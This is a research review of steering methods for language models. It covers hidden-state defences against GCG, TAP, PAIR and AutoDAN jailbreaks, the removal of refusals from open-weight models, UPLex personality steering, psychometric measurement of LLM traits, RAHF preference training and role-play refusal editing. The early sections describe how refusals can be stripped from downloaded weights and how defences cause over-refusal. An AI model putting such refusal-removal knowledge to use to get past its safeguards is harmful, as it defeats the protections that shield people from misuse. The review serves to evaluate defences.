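Several groups have built defences on the same idea as Li's strengthened pattern while trying to avoid its over-refusal. Wu and colleagues trained a small intervention at one layer that moves the hidden states of jailbreak prompts towards those of plain harmful requests, which the model already refuses, and leaves those of other requests nearly unchanged. Although they trained it only on GCG jailbreaks, it also worked against TAP, which uses another language model to write its prompts. On 50 AdvBench requests to Vicuna 7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 90% to 0% and TAP's from 84% to 8%. All six jailbreak methods scored 0% against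 Llama 2 7B with the intervention, but they also scored 0% with a much simpler defence that adds examples of refusals to the prompt.

Gao and colleagues defended models by pulling unusually large or small values in the hidden states back towards the average. They report that this stopped over 98% of jailbreaks on average, with less than a 2% effect on general ability. The results for Llama 2 7B fit these figures. On Vicuna 7B, however, the defence stopped every GCG attempt but only 76% of PAIR's, 58% of DeepInception's and 44% of AutoDAN's. Gao and colleagues suggest that the defence depends on the safety training a model already has, so it helps least on models with weak safety training, which need it most.

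Preserving a model's usefulness is difficult. Ball and colleagues could stop jailbreaks by subtracting their vectors, but this lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, about 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen 1.5 14B. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' edits cut harmful answers in all four models, but it also raised refusals of matched harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 in Gemma 2 9B. It seems much easier to remove refusals without side effects than to add them only for harmful requests.

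### What is left for open-weight models?

A company can run all these defences on its own servers, but a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. In February 2024, Li and colleagues acknowledged among the study's limitations that they had found no effective defence against their own attack once a user has full access. They expected malicious people to exploit open models this way and called on the developers of those models to pay attention. The misuse of open models is still listed as an unsolved problem in the final version.

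This attack does not work on closed models, whose developers can also filter requests and answers, look for signs of abuse and suspend accounts. These protections depend on the company keeping its weights secret, and closed models still have to withstand jailbreak prompts.

Once a developer has published the weights, users can run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should ask what it could do with its refusals removed, because some users will have that version.

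A more durable safeguard would have to be part of the weights. One option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, since steering can't release what a model never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering didn't measurably harm unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also works only when the danger depends on specialist knowledge, so it would do little against harassment or scams, which a model can write with ordinary language skills.

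## How do Li and co-authors steer personality, preferences and role-play?

Li also led the work on UPLex, a method that makes a chat model sound more or less outgoing, curious or anxious. UPLex changes word probabilities during decoding, not the model's activations, so it is steering but not representation engineering. The group's work on preferences and role-play, with Li as a middle author, does use hidden states. The role-play study takes its technique directly from the jailbreaking paper.

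### How UPLex works

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the method, *UPLex*, in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. UPLex covers the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and unstable moods).

The researchers needed examples of how people high or low in each trait talk. They thought safety-trained models would respond poorly to blunt questions, such as whether they are risk-takers, so they borrowed the situational judgement test, which describes a situation and asks what the respondent would do. GPT-4 wrote 400 such questions for each trait, and the researchers kept 200. In one, a partner suggests starting a YouTube channel to share unusual hobbies. GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models answered the questions once as someone extremely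 high in the trait and once as someone extremely low.

A program splits these answers into tokens and builds a lexicon that gives every token in the target model's vocabulary a score for each trait. A token's score goes up by one each time it appears in a "high" answer and down by one each time it appears in a "low" answer. If "party" appears 30 times in the high-extraversion answers and 10 times in the low ones, its raw score is +20. Li and co-authors call the lexicon "unsupervised" because nobody labels individual words, although the answers are labelled as high or low.

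Raw counts give too much weight to common words. A word like "the" can get a large score just because one set of answers is longer, while a rare but informative word gets a score of 2 or 3. Li and colleagues therefore pass each count v through the function S · tanh(v/N), which levels off as v grows. The program sets S and N so that the average positive and negative scores have a preset size. In tests on two models, a medium size lowered extraversion the most.

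The lexicon comes into play after the model has narrowed its choice to the most probable next words. UPLex adjusts the probability p of each remaining candidate:

p′ = p × (1 + α Σ β_t L_t)

Here L_t is the word's score for trait t, and β_t sets how strongly to raise that trait, or lower it if β_t is negative. The sum runs over the five traits, and α sets the overall strength. The program then divides each result by the total of all the results so the probabilities add up to 1 again, and decoding continues as usual.

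Suppose a model has written "This weekend I want to" and has three candidates left. With α = 1 and only extraversion switched on, invented scores give:

| Next word | Original probability | Extraversion score | β = +1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| celebrate | 0.30 | +0.5 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| relax | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| read | 0.20 | −0.4 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

With β = +1, "celebrate" gets 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45. The other two words get 0.45 and 0.12, so the total is 1.02 and the share for "celebrate" is 0.45 / 1.02 = 0.44. With β = −1, "celebrate" gets 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 out of a total of 0.98. Steering makes the same small adjustment at every word, and each word affects the ones after it, so a whole answer can change direction.

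UPLex can only favour words that were already fairly likely, which should keep the text fluent. Li and colleagues found that perplexity hardly changed. For Llama 2 13B, it ranged from 6.99 to 7.87, and the unsteered model had the highest value. But the lexicon ignores context, so "party" gets the same boost after "I can't wait for the" as after "I made an excuse to leave the".

### Results on six models

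Li and colleagues tested UPLex on six open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B and 13B, OpenChat 3.5, Neural-chat, Baichuan2 and Yi 34B. Each model answered the situational questions at five values of β, from −1 to +1, and a judge rated the answers on a five-point scale. Llama 2 13B had these average scores, with one trait steered at a time:

| Trait | β = −1 | Unsteered | β = +1 |
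|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.930 | 4.460 | 4.754 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.470 | 4.565 | 4.525 |
| Extraversion | 2.990 | 3.415 | 3.795 |
| Agreeableness | 4.200 | 4.260 | 4.360 |
| Neuroticism | 3.665 | 3.975 | 4.140 |

Extraversion rose by 0.8 points over the full range, which a reader might well notice. Conscientiousness went from 4.470 to 4.525, and the strongest upward steering left it slightly below its unsteered level. The trait can be steered in Baichuan2, where it rose from 3.310 to 4.650. OpenChat's openness changed more than any other trait, rising from 3.220 to 4.600. The effect seems to depend heavily on the combination of model and trait.

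Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.964 to 0.991 between β and the score, and take them as proof of fine-grained control. But a correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. Scores of 4.00, 4.01, 4.02, 4.03 and 4.04 would give the same perfect correlation as scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Llama 2 7B had the highest correlation of the six models but the smallest change in score, from 4.286 to 4.558. Each correlation also uses only five points, and each point averages all five traits, so a large change in one trait can mask a very small change in another.

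Li and co-authors say UPLex can produce any combination of traits, but they tested only combinations that tend to occur together in people, and only on Llama 2 13B. They raised neuroticism while lowering some of the other four traits. In one of these tests, openness fell by 0.450 and extraversion by 0.415, but conscientiousness fell by only 0.070 and neuroticism rose by only 0.125. They left out harder cases, such as more openness with less extraversion, because the two traits are linked in people and the result would be hard to interpret. That is a fair reason, but the tests therefore don't show whether UPLex can control the traits separately. The experiments also include no prompted or fine-tuned model for comparison, so Li and co-authors support their claim that UPLex gives finer control than those methods only by argument.

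### Who scored the answers?

Llama 2 13B judged the answers, but it was also one of the six models tested and probably generated some of the sample answers used to build the lexicon. A model steered toward extraversion uses more of the words that GPT-4 and Llama 2 use when they act extraverted, and Llama 2 then judges whether the result sounds extraverted. The researchers also seem to have tested the models on the same questions that produced the sample answers. A higher score could therefore partly reflect matching vocabulary.

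Ten volunteers checked the judge's ratings, and their averages were close to Llama 2's. But they rated only unsteered answers, so the check doesn't show whether people notice the steering. The paper is also inconsistent about which models' answers they rated. It lists Llama 2 7B and 13B in one passage, and OpenChat, Llama 2 13B and Yi 34B in another.

Some of the published examples show a clear change. When asked about a family costume party, the unsteered model's answer is to stay in character and enjoy the role-play, while the steered model's is to plan the event and invite everyone. An example of lowered conscientiousness is less convincing. When asked about getting a car serviced on time, the unsteered model gives a nine-step plan. The steered model's answer is shorter but still includes a calendar entry and a reminder a few days ahead.

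The judge may also be biased towards high ratings. It scored all six unsteered models above the midpoint for neuroticism and gave Llama 2 7B more than 4 out of 5 on every trait, although in people high neuroticism tends to go with lower scores on the other four traits. A constant bias would mostly cancel out when comparing steered and unsteered answers, but it would leave less room for scores to rise.

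### Do these scores measure a stable trait?

Even with a perfect judge, it would be unclear whether a language model has a personality to measure. Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) provide the most favourable evidence in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave personality tests to 18 models and found the scores reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts, with better evidence for larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

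Later work is more sceptical. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, which includes items such as "I worry about things" and opposites such as "I keep my cool". A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the difference between its answers is 0, which suggests average neuroticism, and their mean is one point above the midpoint, which suggests a habit of picking high numbers. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to such habits, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

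The order of the questions also affects personality scores. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, shuffled questionnaires 250 times and found large shifts in the scores. Bigger models were steadier, but answers still varied noticeably in models with over 400 billion parameters. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that scores are stable under neutral conditions but shift when the prompt describes a particular place or event.

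UPLex avoids some of these problems because its judge rates written answers, not numbers the model picks for itself. But a written answer about what one would do at a party is still a self-description. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told models to be agreeable and then tested them. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion hardly changed. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questions about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing too often. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09.

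Two of Contreras's other findings are directly relevant to UPLex. The models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on situational questions about the same tendencies, so switching to situational questions doesn't necessarily make the measurement more accurate. And on one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people, so users may rate a method lower than an AI judge does.

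Models' answers to questions about a specific behaviour predict that behaviour better than their Big Five scores do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others' opinions. Within a single conversation, answers to questions about the behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 with what the models then did, about as high as in people. The best Big Five traits reached 0.06 to 0.07. Broad traits predict specific behaviour weakly in people as well, so these low correlations are partly due to the Big Five itself.

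UPLex appears to change how a model writes and which preferences it expresses. Li and colleagues did not test, for example, whether a model with raised conscientiousness checks its work more carefully. They tested single answers, not long conversations. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that observers can see a prompted persona fade over a long chat, even while the model's self-descriptions stay the same. UPLex might resist this fading because it acts on every word.

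### Steering personality through hidden states

Other groups have tried to steer personality by changing a model's activations. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano. They recorded the model's hidden states while it answered other questions in character, and used linear regression to find a direction for each trait.

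The directions detected traits well. Adding them to the hidden states also worked when the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, half of the ten outgoing and half reserved. But this had a limited effect on free writing, and other information in the prompt easily overrode it. UPLex's reported changes are all in free writing, so working on words directly may have an advantage there. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same model with the same judge.

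Researchers also disagree about whether traits have separate directions. Frising and Balcells found the five directions roughly independent, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that a later study by Bhandari and colleagues found them dependent on each other. If they overlap, steering one trait will also change others.

Anthropic's "persona vectors" are narrower and have a clearer safety use. They are directions for tendencies such as flattery, making things up, or malice. Tosato and colleagues report that the vectors can track changes in a model's personality during use and predict unwanted changes.

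### Training a model towards preferred answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is costly and often unstable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, which appeared at ACL in 2024, introduces their method, representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), which uses hidden states to determine what a model should learn.

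The method starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one not. In one variant, a single model learns to write good answers under one instruction and bad answers under another. In the other, the researchers train two copies of the model separately, which they call "a good guy and a bad guy". They then run the same question and answer through the good and bad conditions and take the difference between the hidden states. They train the final model so that its hidden states shift by a multiple of this difference, much as in steering. They use LoRA, which stores the change in a small set of added weights, so the model needs no intervention while it runs.

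Liu and colleagues started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on dialogues and compared RAHF with four other ways of using the same preference data. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers without training a separate scoring model. Another, hindsight relabelling, turns the feedback into instructions. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

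| Method | Average on six benchmarks | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.94 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 55.94 | 73.48% |
| Hindsight relabelling | 55.39 | 61.81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 56.22 | 44.69% |
| DPO | 56.50 | 83.68% |
| RAHF, two models | 56.58 | 86.98% |
| RAHF, one model | 57.27 | 87.44% |

Reinforcement learning scored nearly 30 percentage points below plain fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, which is suspiciously poor. Beating it therefore proves little, and DPO is the more useful comparison. The one-model variant had a clear but moderate advantage over DPO. Human evaluators preferred the variant in 41% of comparisons and DPO in 21%, with ties in the rest. About two-thirds of the variant's gain over the starting model on the six benchmarks came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

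The preference-learning step seems to matter. When the researchers left it out and took the difference directly from the starting model, as in earlier representation engineering, results on AlpacaEval and another conversation test were worse. RED, the group's February 2024 fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, appeared at the same conference.

### Role-play and the limits of a character's knowledge

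In *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2025) worked with researchers from Tencent to study the problem of role-playing chatbots knowing things their character should not. For example, a chatbot playing Gandalf should not know who killed Harry Potter's parents. They used GPT-4o to write a large set of questions of five kinds: ordinary questions, questions about another fictional world, questions that contradict the character's description, questions with a false premise, and questions about events the character did not witness.

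Models did well when a question conflicted with the description in their prompt, but struggled when they had to use their own knowledge of the story to notice the conflict. GPT-4o scored 1.99 out of 2 on questions about another world and 1.38 on questions about events the character had missed.

The model's hidden states may explain this. On a map of the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, questions that conflict with the prompt were separate from ordinary questions, in a area the authors call the "rejection region". Most questions with a false premise or about a missed event overlapped with ordinary ones, in the "direct response region". Classifiers trained on the hidden states also had more trouble recognizing the conflicts in these overlapping kinds of questions, which is evidence beyond the map.

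To move conflicting questions towards the rejection region, the team reused the jailbreaking study's method for strengthening the safety pattern, replacing harmful and harmless questions with conflicting and ordinary ones. Unlike the jailbreaking study's basic method, the new method intervenes only if the hidden state is already similar enough to the rejection direction. This should reduce the over-refusal that Li and colleagues encountered in February 2024.

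The researchers compared the edit with a prompt that tells the model when to refuse, with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA. These are average scores for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Question | Prompt | Fine-tuning | LoRA | Edited hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.86 |
| Another fictional world | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Contradicts the description | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
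| False premise | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Event the character missed | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

The main advantage of the edit is that it hardly affects answers to ordinary questions, while both kinds of training make them worse. However, the scores are averages over nine criteria, mostly things like style and consistency, rather than refusal rates, so a model can lose points without wrongly answering anything.

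GPT-4o wrote the questions and scored the answers in that table. When three other AI judges scored Llama 3 8B's answers, the edit averaged 1.54 overall, compared with 1.55 for both kinds of training and 1.49 for the prompt. Five fans of the novels also rated that model's answers. On events the character had missed, they gave the edit 1.02, the same as the prompt, and both kinds of training 1.14. The edit probably scored low on these questions because the program edits only hidden states that already lean towards rejection, and the model represents most questions about missed events as ordinary ones.
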